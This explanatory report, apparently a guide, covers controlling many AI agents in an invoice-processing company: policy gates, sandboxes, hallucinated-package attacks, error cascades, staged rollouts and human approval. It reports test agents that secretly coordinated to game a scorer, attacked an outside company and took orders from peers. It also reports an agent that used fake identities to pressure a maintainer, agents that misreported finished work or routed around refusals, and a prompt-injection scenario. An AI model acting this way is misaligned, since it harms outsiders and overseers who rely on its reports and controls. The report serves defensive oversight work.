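2. A policy gate compares the action with 17 fixed rules and allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. If nobody answers the request for approval, the gate refuses.
3. The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. Jing assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and tested 313 cases, among them 117 working attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for instance by writing a file's path in an unusual way. The results show what each layer contributed:

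| Controls | Disguised attacks allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is an operating system feature that limits where a program can write. Without it, the separated roles still allowed nearly a third of the attacks. Checking the file's exact contents just before running it made no difference to these attacks, but with this check 90.3 per cent of changes made after approval were blocked, up from 61.3 per cent.

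Telling a model to be careful was far less effective. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require approval for anything dangerous, then asked them to judge a sample of the cases. They allowed between 89.8 and 100 per cent of the disguised attacks. All five runs of a case gave the same decision only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time. The models refused fewer legitimate tasks, at most 1 in 30, but this comparison is rough because the samples were different.

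The 7.7 per cent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox that counts every request for approval as granted. That assumption is pessimistic if a careful person answers the requests and about right if another agent does. When Jing ran the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it (7.6 per cent) had an effect. But they weren't the five that the simulation had predicted, so the close match is partly luck. One of the attacks that worked deleted a file on a different drive, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletion.

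The gate's main drawback was that it blocked some legitimate work. It refused six of 54 tasks, all because the gate and the sandbox allowed different folders, so better configuration might prevent many of these refusals. The log was also slow. With 50,000 entries, looking up the oldest one took 676 milliseconds at first and 228 after a repair, and the lock that stopped records from disappearing made each write about 4.5 times slower. The gate used no tokens, whereas the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. At that price, getting a model's opinion on each of the invoice company's 8,000 daily invoices would cost $1,760 a day, though the cheapest model cost about 400 times less than the most expensive.

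Jing tested one computer with one operating system and left out collusion between agents. The fixed gate can't share a language model's blind spot, but whoever answers its approval requests might. In the invoice company, those requests should go to the clerk, not another agent.

### Rereading the invoice or calling the supplier

For the invoice company, the choice of check depends on where the error starts:

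| What goes wrong | Another company's model rereads the mail | A program checks the purchase order | The clerk calls the number on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a digit in a new account number | Often catches it | Doesn't catch it | Catches it |
| The agent takes a credit note for an invoice | May catch it | Catches it | No call takes place |
| The false director sends a new account number | Catches it only if the email looks suspicious | Doesn't catch it | Catches it, unless the attacker also controls the phone |
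| A stranger invoices for goods nobody ordered | May catch it | Catches it | No call takes place |

(These are judgements from the design of each check, not measured results.)

A second model is weakest as a check on the third row. Even if it reads the false email perfectly, it will report the same account number that the first agent entered, and so will a third or fourth reader. The supplier can confirm by phone whether the account is its own.

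At ten minutes a call, phoning to check all 8,000 daily invoices would take 1,333 hours a day. Checking only the 20 daily requests for new bank details would take 800 hours a year, assuming 240 working days. If a clerk's time costs $50 an hour, that is $40,000 a year. Preventing one loss of the average size reported to the FBI, about $123,000, would pay for three years of those calls.

The company could therefore check every invoice against its purchase order, phone to confirm every change of bank details, and have a strong model from another developer read the documents that the agent is likely to misread. That model should record its own reading before it receives the agent's.

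### A short audit

Someone who didn't build the system can look for hidden sharing in an afternoon or two, using a test copy:

1. Write down which model the agent and each checker run on, including any model they switch to when the usual one is unavailable. Two vendors may be renting the same one. Then give the checker wrong payments prepared by the agent and by other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, makes this comparison to distinguish a checker that accepts too much in general from one that is especially lenient with its own errors. It also adjusts for some models' errors being easier to accept than others'.
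2. For the supplier, the amount, the account number and the authority for any change, trace where the agent got the fact and where the check got it. If both trails lead to the same email, count one source.
3. List everything that the agent can write and the checker can read. Plant a note that the director has confirmed a new account, and see whether the checker treats it as evidence.
4. Try to make an agent approve its own request, first through the programming interface, then through a second agent, and then with the checker's token. Look also for a single account that could alter both the agent and the check, such as the owner of a blueprint to which both belong.

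## Keeping one error from spreading across many agents

Even a well-separated second check looks at one payment at a time. It could reject the same wrong payment from 50 agents, and the clerk who handles the rejections might treat them as 50 small mistakes. The company also has to watch the agents as a group, because an error can reach many of them in three ways:

| How the error spreads | Invoice example | Typical sign | First step |
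|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents meet the same trigger | Every agent misreads one accounting program's credit notes | The same unusual action from agents that had no contact | Block the trigger for all agents |
| One agent's output becomes another's input | A false note about a supplier's account reaches other agents | Later errors trace back to one note or message | Quarantine the note and everything based on it |
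| An update changes every agent at once | A new model version starts ignoring minus signs | Errors begin when the change takes effect | Go back to the old version |

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) defines "monoculture collapse" as agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs, and "conformity bias" as agents reinforcing each other's errors. Isolating the agents from one another would stop conformity bias, but it would not fix a weakness they already share.

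### Invented package names

The best-measured shared trigger comes from programming. Programmers rely on packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Language models that write code sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker can find out which names the models invent, register one and upload malware under it. Anyone who then installs the package the model suggested gets the malware.

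Invoice agents are exposed to this risk if they are allowed to write and run code. If a large supplier started sending invoices in an unfamiliar file format, many agents would write similar programs to read it, and several might ask for the same non-existent package. If the agents can also install packages themselves, no programmer has a chance to question the name.

In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming tasks to each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2), producing 199,840 outputs. In November, Churilov checked the suspicious package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package references were invented. Earlier versions of the study gave higher rates, mainly because they counted some correct code as an error. A study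 of models from 2024 found averages of 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source ones, so the best models have barely improved.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names. Installation software fetches whatever the registry holds under a name, whichever model suggested it, so an attacker who registers one of these names once can reach users of models from four companies. A customer who switches between those companies is still exposed. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a real package's name, so a person glancing at the code could easily miss them.

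The danger from any single name is small. The models mentioned the 104 names 2,699 times, so each appeared, on average, about once in 7,700 outputs. One company would rarely encounter a given name, but an attacker can wait for requests from everyone who uses these models. Attackers also can't register four of the names, because they belong to a section of npm that only the Ember organisation can add to.

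Attackers don't seem to be rushing to register the rest. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 25, or about 1 per cent, were on a registry six months later, and at least one of those had carried malware. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names on 30 April, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts registrations. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others. That is reassuring, but the experiment could reliably detect an increase only if the registration rate rose to about 10 per cent.

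At least 23 other package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The models answered without tools, so these results don't show how often an agent would install a bad package. Churilov notes that an agent that can look up packages might not invent them at all.

### Approved lists, pinned versions and holds

Checking that a package exists doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker creates the package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for suspicious packages and found that half of the 179 suggestions it flagged were already on PyPI and would have passed an existence check. Those packages are not necessarily malicious. The detector judged them largely by how many people maintained them and whether they linked to a code repository, and one of the flagged names belongs to a Mozilla project.

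Passing the task to a related model didn't help much. When a small Llama model kept suggesting suspicious software packages, Raj and Sahu gave the task to a larger Llama model, which failed on about 84 per cent of the same prompts. They didn't test a fallback model from another family, and they had written many of the prompts to provoke models into inventing packages.

An approved-package list is much stronger. The company reviews each package the agents need, and a program blocks all others, including any invented name that an attacker has registered. Invoice agents probably need few packages, so the list should be short. The main weakness is that someone could add an invented name to the list. A person should approve each addition, starting from the project's own website and not from the agent's suggestion, because two agents on the same model may accept the same invented name.

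Pinning a version means recording which release of a package to install, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. If an attacker later takes over a package that the company already uses, the agents keep installing the old, safe release. But pinning offers no protection the first time an agent asks for an invented package name. If someone pins the attacker's package by mistake, all 200 agents will install the same malware, so pinning should come after approval.

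A registry can also hold a name so that nobody else can use it. When npm removes malware, it may leave an empty placeholder, and 13 of the 23 names with a malware history had one. Holds protect everyone, including companies that keep no approved list, but the registry has to know which names to hold. After receiving an earlier version of Churilov's list, PyPI's security team said PyPI's rules left 41 of the names open to registration. New models will also generate new names. I would treat holds as a useful extra that the company doesn't control.

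### When one agent's output becomes another's input

Reid and colleagues give an invented example of how a small misreading can grow. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the production agent reorganises the factory, and the logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. Only the first agent misreads anything, and the others act sensibly on the wrong number.

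To measure such cascades, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied six frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a single false claim and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output stated the claim or depended on it. They describe the spread with an equation like those used for epidemics. If $s_i(t)$ is the chance that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$, then

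$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + (1-s_i(t))\left[1 - \prod_{j \in N(i)} (1-\beta\, s_j(t))\right]$$

$N(i)$ is the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads, $\beta$ is the chance that one of them passes the error on, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. The term in square brackets is the chance that agent $i$ picks up the error from at least one of the agents it reads.

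In a group where every agent could talk to every other, the best-fitting value of $\beta$ was 0.37. At that value, an agent that reads three others that all hold the error has a 75 per cent chance ($1 - 0.63^3$) of adopting it in the next round. In more hierarchical groups, $\beta$ was between 0.67 and 0.92. The value of $\delta$ was never above 0.025, so agents that had adopted the false claim almost never dropped it.

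When few agents hold the error, the equation predicts growth if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. Here $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the network, reflects how strongly the agents' messages feed back into the group. If every agent reads $d$ others, it equals $d$. Because $\delta$ is so small, almost any group whose messages travel in loops meets this condition. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero and never meets it, but an error can still travel from one end of the chain to the other.

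In *Hallucination Cascade*, a counterexample, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Xie and colleagues followed one planted claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged a score over everything the agents wrote, and that score came partly from another language model. Later agents may remove many weak claims and still pass on a plausible false one. I wouldn't assume that a chain of agents makes errors worse, or count on it to remove them. Giving each invoice agent the original document as well as another agent's summary seems an easy precaution.

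Errors do the most damage in agents whose messages reach many others. In the invoice company, an error in the shared supplier record can do similar damage, because every agent reads the record before paying. To contain an error, the company needs to know where it went. Xie and colleagues added a software layer that traces claims from message to message and intervenes when a false one spreads. In at least 89 per cent of runs, the planted error had not taken hold by the end. The company can do a simpler version of this tracing with the "based on" field in its invoice agents' notes.

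Agents can also reinforce an error by agreeing with one another. Reid and colleagues point out that each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the rest to agree, even in a vote, if the agents can see one another's votes. Collecting all the answers before revealing any of them removes that pressure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, to test its models on a set of hacking exercises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

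Impossible tasks were a common trigger for the agents before they had any contact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198. Had the agents stayed isolated, OpenAI might have seen many separate attempts to cheat. Instead, the agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own exercises to run experiments whose results would help the group.

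The agents also took orders from one another. One agent hesitated because attacking an outside company wasn't part of its task. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few argued against particular tactics.

Monitoring each agent separately would have missed much of this. In a single log, an agent might ask an odd question, save a file or run a test that doesn't help with its task. Any of these could be an isolated quirk, and the plan becomes visible only when someone compares the logs. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, recalls first assuming that a few agents had broken out separately. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the people who led the response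 to a related outage in July didn't realise what it meant. METR also found small falsifications by the agents in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Monitoring individual agents can still help. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors weren't running on these tests. The claim probably makes them look better than they are, since OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

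METR's numbers are approximate too. Its three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. An invoice company's agents are also less likely to behave this way, because OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards. It found that its normal product settings can make such attacks over 100 times rarer.

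### Telling coordination from repetition

Suppose 40 invoice agents all try to change the same supplier's account within an hour. They may have read the same false email, or one may have left a note that the others followed. To find out which, the company should compare when each agent read the email, read the note and acted. An agent that acted before the note existed can't have been following it. If an agent uses a reference number that appears in none of its own documents, it probably got the number from another agent.

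Coordinated agents may do different things. For example, one may collect account numbers while another tests payment limits. A search for identical actions won't find them, so the company should also record which shared files and services each agent uses, and raise an alert when agents with no common task start exchanging data.

A tester can then give the same documents to fresh copies of the agents that share no storage. If the copies make the same error, it can arise without contact between agents, and the company should deal with the email or the agents' shared weakness. If they don't, the company should look harder at what passed between the original agents.

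When agents have been coordinating, stopping the most active one still lets the others communicate. The company has to close the channel, pause every agent that used it, and keep a copy of the messages. Deleting the messages alone may achieve little. OpenAI's repairs in early July happened to wipe the agents' message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

### Releasing an update in stages

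A new model version or a change to shared instructions can give all 200 agents the same fault at the same moment. Suppose an update makes one action in 1,000 go wrong. If each agent takes 30 actions an hour, together they take 200 × 30 × 25 = 150,000 actions in 25 working hours, a little over three days, and about 150 of those will go wrong.

The company could instead give the update to four agents first. In the same 25 hours they take 3,000 actions, so about three will be bad, and the chance of at least one is

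$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

If all is well, the company can extend the update to 20 agents and then to the rest. Larger stages reveal rarer faults:

| Agents with the update | Actions in 25 hours | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 3 bad actions; 95% chance of at least one | 0.3; 26% |
| 20 | 15,000 | 15; almost certain | 1.5; 78% |
| 200 | 150,000 | 150; almost certain | 15; almost certain |

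These chances hold only if the fault strikes at random, and many faults need a trigger. If the new version misreads only one supplier's credit notes, and that supplier sends them on the last day of the month, a trial that ends on the 20th will miss the fault, even if it affects one action in 1,000 over the whole month. An attacker who knows a phrase that fools the new version can also wait to use it until every agent runs that version. The trial agents should therefore process the company's planted bad payments and false messages as well as the ordinary mail.

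A trial also reveals a bad action only if someone notices it. If staff notice only one in ten bad actions, the chance that they notice any during the trial falls from 95 to 26 per cent. A supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment, so three days without complaints are weak evidence that the payments were correct. Checking all 3,000 actions against purchase orders and confirmed account numbers would be better than waiting for complaints.

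During the trial, the checker should stay on its old version, or it may have the same fault as the agents it checks. The four agents also shouldn't write to the memory that the other 196 read, because one bad note could spread the fault to agents that don't have the update.

None of this is possible if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. Churilov asked DeepSeek for a model that was nominally version 3.2, but some responses from that period carried a different model's identifier. Where a vendor offers fixed versions, the company should choose one and keep the previous version available. It should also log each response's model identifier and pause the rollout if the identifier changes.

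### Limits and stops for all the agents together

Even with a spending limit on each agent, the combined loss can be large. If 200 agents may each pay out 10,000 a day, together they can pay out 2 million a day. The payment service should keep one running total for all of them and set aside each amount before it sends the money. Otherwise, two agents could both see the last 10,000 as available and both spend it.

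The company can limit particular actions in the same way. Its agents normally handle 20 requests for new bank details a day. A shared limit of 40 would seldom interrupt legitimate work, though a merger between two banks could push requests past it overnight. A fault that causes one wrong change a day would never reach the limit, so the company still needs its other checks.

Alerts should be based on how many different agents do the same unusual thing. Suppose that, in any given hour, each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of asking for a package that isn't on the approved list. Together, the 200 agents make one such request every five hours on average. If the requests are unrelated, three or more agents will make one in the same hour only about once in 110 working days. An alert at three would therefore cause few false alarms, and three requests for the same package would be even more suspicious.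 For payments, the company should also compare account numbers, and stop payment immediately if the same new number appears in the records of several unrelated suppliers, even if a different agent made each change.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause the activity that triggered a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI hopes eventually to make these shutdowns fully automatic. The invoice agents could take another 3,000 actions in half an hour, so the payment service should pause their activity first and let people investigate afterwards. It can do this by refusing the agents' requests, which works even if the agents ignore an order to stop.

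Attackers can exploit a stop that is too broad. If a burst of false emails could halt every payment, an attacker could keep the company from paying its suppliers. An alert about bank details should freeze changes to bank details and payments to recently changed accounts, while payments to long-standing accounts continue. An alert about packages should block new installations. When the cause is unknown or the agents seem to be coordinating, the company should stop everything. It can restart with four agents once a person has found the cause.

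## Which assumptions of human oversight still hold

Most of the company's controls rely on a person to take the final step. A clerk answers requests for approval, a manager reads the agents' reports, and someone in security responds to alerts. Human oversight includes every way people monitor, approve, correct or stop an operator's actions, and companies developed most of these methods to supervise staff. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current controls assume systems that run briefly, do a narrow job or have a person in the loop. The invoice agents run all day, and nobody watches most of what they do.

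Supervising a clerk depends on at least seven assumptions:

| Assumption | Verdict for agents | What has to support or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can trace each action to a person | Holds with changes | Records of who granted each permission |
| Separate approvals come from separate people | Fails | Approvers whom the company knows, with their own evidence |
| The supervisor can keep pace | Fails | Limits set in advance, samples and a few reliable alerts |
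| The operator's report is usable evidence | Fails | Records from the bank and the database |
| Training and sanctions change conduct | Fails | New instructions or permissions, followed by new tests |
| The supervisor stays attentive and understands the work | Holds with changes | Fewer decisions, with the consequences on the screen |
| Someone can stop the operator | Holds with changes | A stop outside the agent, and a delay before irreversible steps |

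### Tracing an action to a person

A manager who finds a wrong payment needs to know whom to ask and who is responsible. The agent's token identifies a clerk, but she may only have started the morning's run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter condition, that the system's behaviour should be traceable to someone who understood and could influence it.

For most invoices, the person responsible is the manager who set the agents' permissions. The company should therefore record who granted each permission, why, and when somebody last reviewed it. With that record, the assumption that a responsible person can be identified still holds, although responsibility often moves from the clerk to the manager.

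### Approvals from people who may not exist

Two agents can satisfy a two-approval rule without giving the company two independent opinions. An agent can also invent people to make one opinion look like several.

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet during tests at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in ten of the 122 runs of a hacking exercise that used several models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

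AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agents differed from the systems customers use. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI can't yet say how far the agent treated the exercise as fiction or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The company told ABC News that the field needs stronger shared standards for building and securing such tests (*AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack*, 2026).

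Even with those caveats, the case shows that it isn't safe to assume each name belongs to a different person. One agent might pose as several employees of a supplier and write to the invoice company in support of a change of bank details. The maintainer's refusal is evidence that a person can still be a useful check, but AISI concedes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The company should accept approvals only through logins issued to its own staff, and at least one approver should get the facts from a source other than the request.

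### Keeping pace with 6,000 actions an hour

A supervisor can follow a clerk who takes 30 actions an hour, but nobody can follow 200 agents, so companies use software to pick out suspicious actions for people to review. The reviewers still have a surprising amount of work.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is part of an attack, and that the software detects 95 per cent of those. Suppose also that it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of legitimate actions. In an hour, the 6,000 actions then produce

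$$6{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.95 = 0.57 \text{ real alerts}$$

$$6{,}000 \times 0.9999 \times 0.01 \approx 60 \text{ false alerts}$$

Of the 60.57 alerts an hour, 0.57 are real, or 0.94 per cent. At a minute each, the alerts fill one reviewer's whole hour, and a minute isn't long enough to phone a supplier. Over an eight-hour day she would look at about 485 alerts, four or five of them real.

Catching more attacks wouldn't help much. If the software caught every attack, it would add 0.03 real alerts an hour, and there would still be 60 false ones an hour. For half the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about one in 10,500 legitimate actions.

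Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for software that checks the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The software wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If the same rates applied to attacks on the invoice agents, the reviewer would get about 24 alerts an hour, 2 per cent of them real. The software's first stage, a quick check of each action, missed only 6.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions but wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. On its own, it would produce 510 alerts an hour, about one in 900 of them real.

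The company can do better by looking for events that should never occur in legitimate work. Security Management's *The Authority Gap* recommends canary data, fake records that no real task requires. The invoice company could add a fictitious supplier to its database, and any agent that tried to pay that supplier would trigger an alert. Such alerts would rarely be false, but they would miss any attack that didn't touch the fake record.

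Random sampling is better at finding recurring faults than single attacks. A reviewer who checks 60 random actions an hour, 1 per cent of the total, would probably miss a single attack. But if a fault affects one action in 100, the 480 actions she checks in an eight-hour day will include about five examples, with a 99 per cent chance of at least one.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

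A manager can usually accept a clerk's word that a task is done, because the clerk knows what she did and may lose her job if she lies. The manager does not have these reasons to trust an agent's report.

In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to delete an email containing a secret password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after discussing alternatives with the researcher, it reset the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because the reset had removed only Ash's access to the mailbox.

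Reports can also be incomplete. When a researcher asked another agent, Jarvis, to list the emails from a 12-hour period, it listed six. When the researcher asked it to check its work, it listed 18.

People often believe an agent's reports about its work even when they can check them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched participants supervise a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log even though the cart contained only two. In a later study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. More explanation from an agent can therefore make an error more convincing.

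Security Management suggests storing the reasoning behind an agent's important actions. This record may help investigators, but research cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Investigators should therefore check the stored reasoning against other records.

Anthropic's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and the t
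ool outputs made the reviewer less accurate.

The invoice company can apply the same principle to its daily report. The number of payments should come from the bank, and the list of changed accounts from the supplier database. The agents' own figures are still worth collecting, because comparing them with these records takes little effort and a mismatch can warn of a problem. If the agents report 1,000 prepared payments but the queue contains 997, someone should look for the missing three.

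### Correcting an agent without training it

Managers expect a clerk to learn from a reprimand and to worry about getting another. However, training had only a weak effect on the hospital staff described earlier, and an agent processes a threat in its instructions like any other text.

Refusing an agent's request doesn't reliably correct it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the coding agent Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received. But the alternative may be worse than the original plan. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing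 site, and an automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. For example, an invoice agent might tidy up supplier records while preparing a payment. The company should respond to such a mistake by removing the permission or changing the instructions, then repeating its tests. Sanctions still make sense for people and firms, such as a manager who widened the agents' permissions without authority or a vendor that broke its contract.

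### Attention and understanding

Human oversight assumes that a person who approves an action will notice when something is wrong with it. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 720 actions out of 10,000 that would normally have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer allowed 713 of them, and a careful person might have allowed about as many.

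Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous permission request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

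The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a finance clerk who has to answer for a lost payment may be more careful. But an independent experiment also found that people approve many unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then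 asks to send to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this last step has no obvious reason to refuse, because the recipient is correct and the agent is allowed to send files.

The volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a statement of what sending the file would do, and approved 24 per cent. This group took 33 seconds instead of 16 and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A third group saw the same facts as a plain log and approved 32.5 per cent, but the difference between the second and third groups may be due to chance. The added facts probably did more to reduce unsafe approvals than their arrangement did.

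Errors that don't cause a visible failure are especially hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They readily found faults that made a test fail, but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. The misread credit note is a silent fault because the payment looks normal and nothing crashes.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, may explain some of these misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

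Automation bias may be weaker in people who know the work. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no evidence of the bias, all of which gave experts tasks from their own field. Studies that did find the bias found much less of it when experts worked on such tasks. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. This is a good reason to assign approvals to clerks who know the suppliers and to allow them enough time.

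Even an expert can't judge what the screen doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

Asking people to approve plans may work better than asking them to approve individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but they show that people are willing to refuse. The assumption can hold if the reviewer makes a few decisions a day, sees what each one would do, and can check the facts.

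### Stopping an agent

A supervisor can tell a clerk to stop and, if necessary, lock her out. Companies can still do this with agents, provided the payment service enforces the stop and it doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation.

AISI found it easier to stop the agents than to notice that they needed to be stopped. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran. With a similar delay, the invoice agents would take 144,000 actions over three eight-hour days.

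Some stops can be automatic. Claude Code's automated mode returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and the program ends if no user is present. This limits an agent that keeps looking for a way around a refusal, but it doesn't stop one whose harmful actions are all approved.

People may also get better at intervening. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than new ones but also interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent of sessions to more than 40 per cent, and interruptions from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Interrupting the agent instead of approving each action may be sensible for programmers, because they can often restore an earlier version of their code. But an interruption can't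 bring back a payment that has left the bank, so the company still needs the two-day hold on new accounts.

### What people should still decide

Some security specialists think that companies can mostly extend to AI agents the practices they already use for staff with privileged access. SC Media quotes the heads of two security companies, who recommend minimal permissions for each agent, continuous monitoring and access that someone can revoke immediately. One of them, Aviv Nahum, would include agents in existing insider-risk programmes, which look for employees who might misuse their access.

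Much of an insider-risk programme carries over to agents. Limited access protects the company whether a clerk or an agent goes wrong, and canary records work on both. Other parts need changing. These programmes often compare an employee with her own past behaviour, but a new model version can change how all 200 agents behave overnight. Investigators also look for motives such as debt or resentment, which won't help them find an agent that has misread an invoice.

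In Security Management, Steve Tidwell goes further and argues that people who review individual transactions at machine speed are only a rubber stamp. He would have them check the rules and limits instead. The approval data and the alert arithmetic both support him on routine actions. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people who supervise only from a distance discover harm to individuals late. For example, the totals may look normal while one small supplier goes unpaid for weeks.

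Others hold that a person must decide whenever someone's rights or an irreversible loss are at stake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes, even though the testers in its own study caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Those testers were answering one prompt among many, with no separate source to consult. A clerk who handles 20 changes of bank details a day and phones each supplier is much more likely to catch a fraudulent one. A person can also listen to an objection and change the decision, which matters to a supplier whose account the company is about to close.

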